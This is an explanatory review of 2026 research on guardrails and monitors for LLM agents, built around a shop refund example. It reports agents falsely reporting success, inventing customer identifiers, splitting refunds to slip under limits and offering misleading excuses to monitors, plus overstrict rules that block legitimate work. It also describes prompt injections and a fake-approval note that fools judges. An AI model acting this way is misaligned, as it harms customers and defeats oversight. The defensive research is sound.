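An agent can try to predict what an action will do instead of asking whether the action is wrong. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". A second model predicts the page that would follow, and the agent changes its plan if that page shows an error or an unintended charge. Researchers call a model that makes such predictions a world model. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), agents use world models either to compare several possible actions or to screen and rewrite an action they have already proposed.

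WebDreamer, a method from 2025, compares possible actions in this way. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to reject all of them. A world model describes the page that each action would lead to, and a judge scores the outcomes. If none scores high enough, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent carries out the best action so far, even if its score is still too low.

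This method solved 24.5% of 233 web tasks with Qwen3-VL-Plus, while WebDreamer and an agent that simulated nothing each solved 22.7%, or four fewer tasks. On a subset of 56 tasks, simulation, feedback from the judge and advice from the world model each added one solved task. The gain was larger with GLM-4.5V, which solved 12 of the 56 tasks without simulation, 19 with WebDreamer and 21 with the new method.

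Inaccurate predictions could explain the weak results. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested this by giving the agent perfect predictions. At each step, the agent proposed three actions. The researchers saved the state of the virtual computer, then carried out each action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. A judge chose an action after seeing the real outcomes. In other runs, the judge saw only written predictions or no outcomes.

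They also varied whether the agent had a tutorial for the task. The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs, for Qwen3-VL 32B on 360 desktop tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

| What the judge saw | No tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Written prediction, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Written prediction, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
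| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

Without a tutorial, a perfect view two steps ahead added 3.2 points. A tutorial added ten points without any simulation, and adding real screenshots to it then helped very little. When Nguyen and colleagues reran WebDreamer without tutorials, it scored 47.0% and 47.5%, no better than the judge alone. Most of the tutorials were written by a language model that had searched the web and been given the starting screen, so they are fairly easy to produce. For the shop's agent, a clear procedure for late refunds would probably help more than a model that predicts the next screen.

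Better predictions did not help because the agent used them badly. A language model classified 2,116 failed runs in which the judge received real screenshots. Most often, the agent treated the task as finished when it was not. The next most common problem was that the judge could not identify which outcome was progress, and it often chose an action that had already failed. All the agents in this study used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models might make better use of the same information.

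In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models, including the larger GPT-5, try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting in the real one. Across four sets of games and robotics tasks, six of the nine did worse with this option, and GPT-5's average rose only from 47% to 48%. Requiring the models to use the copy lowered average performance on all four sets. In FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a grid without falling through the ice, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%, but Qwen2.5-VL 72B's fell from 61% to 45%.

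Agents often simulated only the action they already favoured, which could reinforce a wrong first guess. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing them. Training may also help. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a model trained to predict how computer systems respond to commands. In its 2026 results, accuracy on command-line tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one case, the trained model predicted that an email server would reject unknown recipients before checking its routing settings, so the model changed the right setting first.

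In *TESS* (2026), a language model writes short Python functions that test whether an action is possible and work out its effect. Similar code could calculate exactly how a refund would change an order. Other people's behaviour is much harder to simulate. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that when a language model simulated the board game Diplomacy without knowing the other players' moves, plans looked more successful than they proved in the real game. Similarly, a simulated customer may accept a decision that a real customer would dispute.

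Neither Devil's Advocate nor PreFlect appears to have been independently replicated. PreFlect excludes Devil's Advocate from its comparison on the grounds that step-by-step anticipation is unsuitable for GAIA's long tasks. WebDreamer has had more outside testing, but its gains in those tests were small or absent except with the GLM models.

### Actions that cannot be undone

When the Devil's Advocate agent backtracks, it opens a web address it saved earlier. This returns it to the old page but does not reverse its actions. If the shop's agent sends a refund for the toaster and then backtracks, the order page will open again, but the money will still be gone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also distinguishes between an agent's context, which a developer can always roll back by deleting recent text, and the outside world, where the possibility of rollback depends on the action.

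Neither main study measured how well its method prevents irreversible mistakes. WebArena includes tasks that change a website's content, but Wang, Li and colleagues report only overall success, not the damage wrong actions caused. The PreFlect paper gives the accidental deletion of an important file as a reason for looking ahead, but its agent could only search the web and read pages and files. Both results are therefore weak evidence that looking ahead prevents mistaken payments or deletions.

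Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

- someone has a complete record of the earlier state;
- the agent, or whoever it acts for, can restore that state without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A private edit to a file can meet all three. A refund doesn't meet the last two, because the money is in the customer's account and the customer knows about it. The shop can ask for the money back, but that is compensation, which may take time, cost money or fail. An undo can do harm even when it restores the original state. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row that someone else had since added.

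Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of reversibility. They judged 62% to be read-only. Of the 203 tools that could change something, they put 57% in the most severe class, which includes tools that send anything to outsiders. The labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated. He placed another 67 in a more severe class, so a developer should not assume that an action is reversible just because the tool has an "undo" or "cancel" command.

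An agent that refuses every action it cannot reverse will also refuse some necessary work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a program that, before each call that would change something, searches for a sequence of calls to reverse it. The search uses a person's record of which tools can reverse which others, and at what loss. The program scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the original call if the score is too low.

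On τ²-bench airline tasks, the program raised the average reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker agents but lowered it by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two strongest. In retail, it lowered the reward for five of the six agents, by up to 0.24. Reward does not directly measure prevented harm, and some of the airline gains may come from blocking more calls. The retail losses are still a warning, because an irreversible action can be the right one, such as a refund the customer is owed.

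Reversibility is more useful for deciding when to check than whether to act. The shop's agent can search orders and read the policy freely, since it can fix a mistake there by searching again. It should concentrate its checks just before the refund call, when it has gathered the facts but not yet sent the money. At that point, a list of specific checks covering the item number, the order's age, the photograph, the amount and the original card works better than a general request to reconsider. If it is unclear whether the photograph shows a cracked lid, the agent should ask the customer for another or hand the case to a human before issuing the refund.

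## Guardrails written as rules and enforced by code

A rule-based guardrail applies a checklist in code every time the agent calls the guarded tool, whereas a checklist in the prompt works only if the agent applies it.

### From a sentence of policy to a check

To turn a policy clause into a check, a developer has to decide which call triggers the check, what condition must hold, where the code finds the data for that condition, and what the code does as a result. The code can allow the call, block it, ask a person, or substitute a different action. The shop's refund policy needs all four responses. In each row of the table, the trigger is a call to the refund tool.

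| Policy clause | Condition | Data needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop refunds any item within 60 days | Order is at most 60 days old | Order date, today's date | Allow |
| Later refunds need a photograph | Order has a photograph attached | Order date, attachments | Block if there is none |
| Later refunds are only for faulty goods | Staff have confirmed the fault | Approval record for this item | Ask staff |
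| Money goes back to the original card | Card in the call matches the order | Payment record | Substitute the original card |

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, lists conditions and gives a response. The event can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task. The conditions are short Python functions that return true or false, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. In this language, the photograph clause would look roughly like this:

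```
rule @late_refund_needs_photo
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    order_older_than_days(60)
    !fault_photo_on_file
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The response `llm_self_examine` shows the agent which rule its call would break and lets it choose another action, such as asking the customer for a photograph. Code still controls whether the refund is blocked, and the model chooses only what to do next. AgentSpec's three other responses are `stop`, which ends the run; `invoke_action`, which carries out a prepared action; and `user_inspection`, which waits for a person to approve the call. In the shop, that person should be a member of staff, because customers would approve their own refunds.

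A rule enforced by code still depends on accurate data. If the agent supplied the order's age itself, the code would be checking the agent's belief, which may be wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from the agent's claims. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) goes further by counting a customer's "yes" only once, and only for the exact call the customer saw. It also records each permitted call before the tool runs, so an agent whose payment request times out cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

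A developer must also decide what happens when data is missing. If the order date is unavailable and `order_older_than_days` returns false, the rule above does not apply and the refund goes out. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer to write clauses about confirmation and authorisation as requirements. A requirement such as "Pay only if the order is at most 60 days old or has a photograph" blocks the call when the facts are missing. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, instead let the call proceed if one of their checks crashes, which avoids false blocks. The shop cannot take back a refund, so blocking is the safer default for refunds.

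Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, carry out simulated household tasks and drive simulated cars. In the household tests, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task, and the completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the coding tests, the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code lacked the requested flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs to be harmless. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average coding run. However, the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the rules work on known hazards but are weaker evidence of how they would handle new ones.

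### Clauses that code cannot check

Code can confirm that a photograph is attached to the kettle order, but not that it shows a cracked lid. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, sorted the requirements in three agents' policies by whether code could enforce them. Those it could not enforce fell into four groups:

- rules about tone and manner, such as remaining neutral;
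- bans on making things up;
- procedures for a conversation, such as asking for a traveller's details before the trip's details;
- rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

A developer can sometimes replace such a clause with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble" will get nothing. The shop can require staff to approve the photograph, which keeps the original meaning but takes staff time. The other option is to let a model judge the photograph, but that model will make errors of its own.

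Across the three policies, code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. It could enforce 42 of 51 for τ²-Bench's airline agent, 17 of 18 for CAR-bench's in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for MedAgentBench's medical-records assistant. Most of the checks are simple. The most common check compares a call's arguments with the database, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others reject malformed calls, ask for confirmation through code instead of through the model, or show a fixed message after an action. Only five requirements needed code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of private information.

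A fixed message could also help prevent false reports of success. If code writes "Your refund has been sent" based on the payment record, the agent doesn't have to report the outcome. The agent could still make a false claim in its own words unless the developer also limits what it can write.

The 74% figure applies to policies that are already precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% of them did not state verifiable requirements. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. A company whose only policy on late returns is to "be reasonable" has to decide what that means before it can write a rule.

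### How rules affect task success

Hong and colleagues then ran the three agents with and without the rules. The table shows how often the agents without the rules broke a requirement that code could enforce, and how many tasks the agents completed.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
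| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules, violations of these requirements necessarily fell to zero, because the same code that counted violations in the first condition blocked them in the second. CAR-bench's own policy score, a more independent check that relies partly on a language model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The gains in completed tasks are statistically reliable for CAR-bench and MedAgentBench but not for the 50 airline tasks, where GPT-4o solved six more and GPT-5 one more.

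Blocking an agent's actions can help it complete a task, as Reddy and colleagues explain using τ²-Bench's airline tasks. The airline's tools accept any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a booking against policy, the tool reports success, the database is now wrong, and the agent has no reason to check for a mistake. Silent errors like this made up 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures. A check that blocks the cancellation leaves the booking intact, and the agent can still finish correctly, sometimes just by refusing the request.

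The researchers wrote four checks, which they call gates, to block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not read. With the gates, GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of runs, up from 29.6%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with pass^5 rising from 8% to 26%.

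Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could be due to chance. One task shows why a rule can work where a prompt might not. The customer lies about the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Without gates, the agent succeeded at most once in 16 runs because it accepted the customer's claims. With the gates, which check the database instead, it succeeded in all 16 runs.

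The benefit of gates depends on what the tools already reject. In τ²-Bench's retail tasks, the tools reject many forbidden changes, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when gates were added, though the drop could be chance. If the shop controls its refund tool, the simplest guardrail is a photograph check inside that tool. The benefit may also depend on the model, although GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes and improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with gates in one unrepeated experiment.

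Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Their gates also gave a reason for each rejection, which may have helped the agent recover. Sankar and colleagues separated the effect of blocking a call from the effect of explaining why, using five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average success was 72.7% without rules, 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run, and 70.9% when it also learned which rule it had broken and what to do. The explanation helped four of the five models but not the largest. Their rules did not raise success overall, perhaps because there was little damage to prevent. Forbidden calls took effect in only 28 of the unguarded runs they replayed.

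Yu and colleagues counted safe successes as well as completed tasks. When they added rules to a 26-billion-parameter open model on retail tasks, completed tasks fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, but safe successes rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, because many of the unguarded successes had broken a rule. This gain almost disappears if the policy is read as letting one "yes" from the customer cover several announced changes, since the unguarded agent then already achieves 47.1%. On airline tasks, safe successes rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, and the gain held under both readings of the policy.

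### Rules that block the wrong calls

Code enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. Their cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none wrongly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. A developer therefore needs to measure each rule separately, because one excellent rule can hide several poor ones in the overall score.

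Using a language model to write the rules saves work but introduces errors. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household tasks. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the agent could no longer water a plant. The generated rules had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, so they missed almost three in ten unsafe cases. In the coding tests, some generated rules protected only the files named in the examples.

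Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the airline and retail policies into candidate rules, and found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not work as written. One retail rule blocked every tool until the agent had verified the customer's identity, including the two tools that verify identity, so the agent could never have used any tool. Other rules required the customer's permission just to look up a flight. Simple code found these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments.

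That comparison cannot detect a rule that runs but enforces the wrong condition. For example, a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The generated rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded runs of the unguarded agent. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

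The shop can do the same before it turns on a new rule. Developers can run the rule on past refunds, or let it log violations for a week without blocking anything, and then have someone review the calls it would have stopped, especially those that staff later approved.

Rules can also be correct but too strict for the job. In a second test, on a benchmark of attempts to hijack agents, Sankar and colleagues allowed their agents to read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

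### Predicting a violation before it happens

A rule about a single call works well when that call is the harmful step, as with a refund. But some dangers build up over several harmless steps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Neither action is dangerous by itself, and by the time a rule detects a fire, it is too late to prevent it.

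ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate the chance that a run will end badly. A developer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The program then counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. These form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. During a new run, the program looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

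A version for the shop's late refunds needs only three states:

- **Open:** the agent is handling a late refund and has no photograph.
- **Safe:** the agent has received a photograph or handed the case to a human.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has paid without a photograph.

Suppose past runs contain 100 steps that began in the open state. After 70 of them the case was still open, after 24 it was safe, and after six it was unsafe. The chance of a violation at the next step is 6%, but the agent may get several more chances to make the mistake. If *u* is the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from the open one, then

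*u* = 0.06 + 0.70 × *u*

which gives *u* = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. The agent has an 80% chance of staying safe. With a threshold of 90%, the program intervenes, and with a threshold of 70% it does not. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from the records does not appear impossible. In this example, that raises the risk from 20% to about 22%.

The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the program can't distinguish between two runs in the same state. With the 90% threshold, it would intervene in every open case. If intervening means stopping the run, four out of five of the stopped runs would have ended safely.

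Wang, Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini. The percentage after each setting in the table is the threshold, and a higher threshold means a stricter monitor.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run, 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run, 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run, 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
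| Stop the run, 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting reduced unsafe runs by 94%, but it also reduced completed tasks by 82%. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by the same percentage, so at this setting the monitor was only moderately better than chance at identifying dangerous runs. Warning the agent was a much better trade-off. It reduced unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by 20%, because an agent can carry on after a false alarm.

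The monitor also raised false alarms in simulated driving, where it watched a conventional driving system instead of a language model. At a threshold of 30%, it raised none in the safe scenarios tested and gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning of a violation. At 50%, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe scenarios, and at 70%, in all of them.

The probabilities are rough. Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each model from 30 recorded runs, but by their analysis, guaranteeing the accuracy of the household models takes at least 530. The estimates will also be wrong if the chosen facts leave out something important, such as how long the stove has been on. For the shop, an exact check just before payment is simpler and more reliable than a forecast. Prediction is more useful when no single step is clearly forbidden, or when the harm can only be prevented well before it happens.

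### Safe actions and safe tasks

LeanGuard offers the strongest guarantee for a rule-based guardrail. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the program permits a call only if the call satisfies the rules. The proof excludes a whole class of programming errors, but it protects the shop only if every call that matters passes through the program, the data the program reads is correct, and the rules express what the shop wants. For example, an agent that can also run commands on the shop's server could issue a refund without calling the refund tool.

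A policy clause without a rule gets no protection. In Yu and colleagues' retail tests, 40 violations got past the guardrail, and 21 of them broke two clauses that had no rule, one of which concerned where refunds may be sent. Another 14 broke the clause on customer confirmation, mostly because its rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. When a language model reviewed LeanGuard's runs against the full written policy, it still flagged 5.6% to 6.5% of them, compared with 9.7% of runs without rules. The reviewing model made mistakes, but some of the remaining violations probably involved clauses that nobody had turned into code.

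Even a complete set of rules about single calls can permit a bad sequence of calls. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to £50 without approval. The agent could split a £90 refund into two payments of £45 and stay within the limit each time. To prevent this, the guardrail must keep a history and add up everything already refunded on the order. LeanGuard's rules can refer to past calls, for example by requiring that the agent has read an order before changing it or that it has not already made the same change.

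A guardrail can block a bad action without leading the agent to a good one. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept hitting the same gate and failed all five attempts. The database stayed correct, but the customer got no help.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks, with a language model checking each action. Their results are often cited as evidence of a wide gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. In retail, the checker intercepted 94% of the forbidden actions proposed by one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B. That model completed 21.5% of retail tasks, but it completed only 0.6% of all retail tasks without a violation.

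The checker's main problem was letting violations through, rather than stopping too much. Across both models, runs in which it rejected an action but no tool call failed succeeded 18.7% of the time, only slightly less than the 21.3% for runs with no rejections or errors. Runs with both a rejection and a failed tool call succeeded 7.7% of the time. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer declined to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and used the account that came back. The 94% therefore probably leaves out most of the invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues recommend using code to confirm that every name and number in a call appeared earlier in a customer's message or a tool result, which could catch this kind of violation.

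Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that guarantees the safety of a whole task, only guarantees for single steps or short sequences. They also note that the gap Sah and colleagues measured comes from that one study and needs replication. Safe successes were far more common in the other experiments, which used stronger models and exact rules.

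One way to narrow the gap is to check the whole plan as well as each call. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a structured plan, and a program verifies it against the rules before the agent calls any tool. If the guardrail later blocks an action, the agent can use the verified plan to find a permitted way to continue. Across several benchmarks, the system completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives, with no violations of the written rules. In the kettle example, the plan would include requesting a photograph, so an agent that was blocked for trying to pay too early could see that it had to request one first. But if no rule says the money must go to the original card, a plan that sends it to a different card will also pass.

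## Guardrails that rely on a model's judgement

A developer can use a model to judge conditions that code cannot check, such as whether a photograph shows a cracked lid. The same problem arises with an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, because a click can be harmless on one screen and delete a customer's records on another, and nobody can list every case in advance.

The judge model is separate from the agent, so it can have its own instructions and evidence, unlike a model that reviews its own answer. But developers usually can't make it miss fewer violations without also making it block more legitimate actions.

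### What the judge sees

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested a very simple judge. A prompted language model rates, from 0 to 100, how likely a proposed action is to violate a policy on safety, security, privacy, authorisation or money. A program blocks the action if the rating reaches a threshold.

A judge often needs to see more than the proposed call. "Refund £40 to the original card" may be right or wrong, depending on the order, the photograph and who asked for the refund. Ray tested the effect of who asked, using 123 pairs of identical calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, and the instruction for the other came from text returned by a tool, which an attacker could have written. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When the prompt included the source, the open model Qwen2.5 7B rated the unauthorised call as riskier in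 116 pairs. The 3B version did so in only 15 and gave both calls the same rating in the rest, so extra context helps only if the judge is capable enough to use it.

Extra text also gives attackers a way to influence the judge. Ray took 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. He gave each goal a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved it. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. Gemma 2 9B missed 23% without the note and 80% with it. For the other three judges, which included two Claude models, the change could be due to chance. A rule that looks up the approval in the shop's records would not be affected by such a note.

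The agent's reasoning can mislead a judge too. AISI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, investigated a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor may accept an agent's bad excuses, such as Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated. They also found that, in simulated replays, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. A separate check might therefore catch harm that an agent can recognise but would cause anyway. However, the researchers did not use the answers to block anything, or measure how often the same questions would flag a harmless action.

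### Choosing the threshold

If the shop blocks every refund that the judge rates at 30 or more, instead of 70 or more, it will catch more improper refunds but also block more proper ones. Ray shows that the evidence available to a judge sets the lowest false-block rate it can achieve at each miss rate. A better prompt or model can bring the judge closer to that limit, but only more informative evidence can lower it.

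A developer can set the threshold from violations that people have already confirmed. Suppose the shop has 39 improper refunds on file and wants to miss at most 10% of future ones. In Ray's method, the shop sorts the judge's ratings of those 39 refunds and uses the fourth lowest as the threshold, because (39 + 1) × 10% = 4. The three refunds with lower ratings would get through. The method works only if future violations resemble the ones on file. With fewer than 19 examples, it can meet a 5% limit on missed violations only by blocking everything.

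The table shows the share of acceptable actions that three sizes of Qwen2.5 blocked when Ray set thresholds in this way. The test used 60 tool calls that he selected and labelled.

| Target for missed violations | 3B judge | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 3% | 0% |

The judges did much worse on AgentDojo. Gemma 2 9B blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions to meet the 10% target. It missed only 1% of violations, because the threshold was learned from so few of them that it ended up stricter than necessary. Choosing a larger model is not a dependable solution. None of the 22 other judges that Ray tested on AgentDojo was reliably better than Gemma 2 9B, although the test was too small to detect modest differences.

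A guardrail product may also perform very differently on different kinds of violation. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so Ray measured it at that one setting. It flagged 85% of the violations in his selected set and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, it flagged only 54% of the attackers' goals, with 10% false blocks. Many of those goals look like ordinary requests. A request to send money looks harmless unless the judge knows that the user did not write it.

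Both tests were small. The selected set had only 60 actions, so the 9% is at most five of them. In the AgentDojo test, the classifier read instructions without the events that led up to them, so it might do better with more context.

### False blocks over a long task

A judge that wrongly blocks 9% of acceptable actions will interrupt most long tasks if its errors are independent. If a task needs 30 acceptable actions, all 30 will pass only 0.91³⁰, or about 6%, of the time. At a false-block rate of 1%, all 30 will pass about 74% of the time. To let 90% of such tasks through without a false block, the judge would need a rate of about 0.35%.

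These figures are only an illustration. Ray did not measure the 9% step by step in live runs, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that objects to one harmless search will probably object to the next. The calculation still shows why a developer should not send every action to the judge. If the shop's agent consults the judge only before the refund and before the final message, both pass 83% of the time even at a 9% false-block rate.

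Misses can add up in the same way. If an agent proposes a forbidden refund, gets blocked and rewords the request, the judge has another chance to make a mistake. If the judge misses 15% of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 39%. At a 46% miss rate, like that of Llama Guard 3 on AgentDojo, the chance is 84%. Limiting retries therefore helps prevent violations as well as loops.

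Ray also ran an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B through 949 AgentDojo tasks, with and without a judge that checked each tool call. The table shows two of the settings he tried.

| Judge and threshold | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 70 out of 100 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 50 out of 100 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter setting stopped most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. With the other setting, attacks fell from 45 to 30, which could be due to chance. The harm from the stricter setting is clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a judge. There it blocked 85% of calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

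The agent still completed some tasks despite the blocking, so a blocked call does not necessarily end a task, and the calculation for 30 steps is too pessimistic in that respect. But blocking also changes what an agent does next. When Ray reran 389 of the tasks in pairs, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only when it was present. For the lenient judge, the corresponding numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since the results also shifted slightly when he repeated the unguarded runs.

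The shop can therefore use past refunds to estimate how often a judge would be wrong, but not how the agent would respond to a block. Two agents may behave identically until the first block, after which one hands the case to a human and the other tries to issue the same amount as store credit. The shop can only detect this difference by running live tests with and without the judge.

### Good at judging actions, little help with tasks

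*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested the same guardrail on single actions and on complete tasks, using agents that operate a desktop computer. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a text description of the elements on the screen, and the agent's proposed action, but not the earlier steps. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe.

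The action test has 324 examples, which people labelled using the same information. Some come from ordinary runs of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. For others, the researchers interrupted a run and had a language model propose the first step of a different task, either ordinary or subtly unsafe. The rest come from tasks to which the researchers had added a hazard. The table shows how often three models gave the right label.

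| Source of the action | Examples | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 49 | 100% | 87.8% | 73.5% |
| Proposals for another task | 112 | 83.0% | 45.5% | 66.1% |
| Deliberately unsafe proposals | 105 | 83.8% | 74.3% | 57.1% |
| Tasks with an added hazard | 58 | 50.0% | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| All | 324 | 79.9% | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The researchers also tested DeAction, a guardrail from an earlier study, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had scored 84% on its developers' own benchmark but scored 58% here, and it recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions. Like Llama Guard 3, it was less accurate on a new set of violations.

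For the test of complete tasks, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built 45 tasks from 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. They kept the instructions the same but changed the computer's contents so that an obvious shortcut would do damage, and they always left a safe way to finish. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The researchers added visits to other sites, which the agent must keep, so deleting the entire browsing history clears the YouTube history but counts as an unsafe completion.

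They then ran the agent alone and with Gemini, the most accurate judge in the action test. When Gemini blocked an action, its output included a reason, and the agent could propose another action. The run ended after three rejected proposals in the same situation.

| Version | Safe success | Unsafe completion | Ended after rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 62.2% (28 tasks) | 37.8% (17) | – |
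| Agent with guardrail | 62.2% (28 tasks) | 33.3% (15) | 4.4% (2) |

The guardrail turned one unsafe completion into a safe success and stopped another. It also stopped one run that had succeeded safely without it, so the number of safe successes stayed at 28. With only 45 tasks, a change of one or two could easily be chance, but the guardrail clearly left most of the problem unsolved.

The overall score of 79.9% was a poor guide to performance in the full tasks because it came mostly from actions unlike those in them. Two-thirds of the examples were proposals for some other task, which a judge can often spot by comparing them with the user's instruction. Gemini had a further advantage because Gemini 3 Pro Preview had written those proposals.

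The 58 actions from the hazard tasks are much closer to those the guardrail judged in the full test. On these, Gemini scored 50.0%, while approving every action would have scored 53.4%. Its published scores imply that it recognised at most two of the 21 unsafe actions, and a guardrail that approves nearly all the harmful steps can do little to change the outcome.

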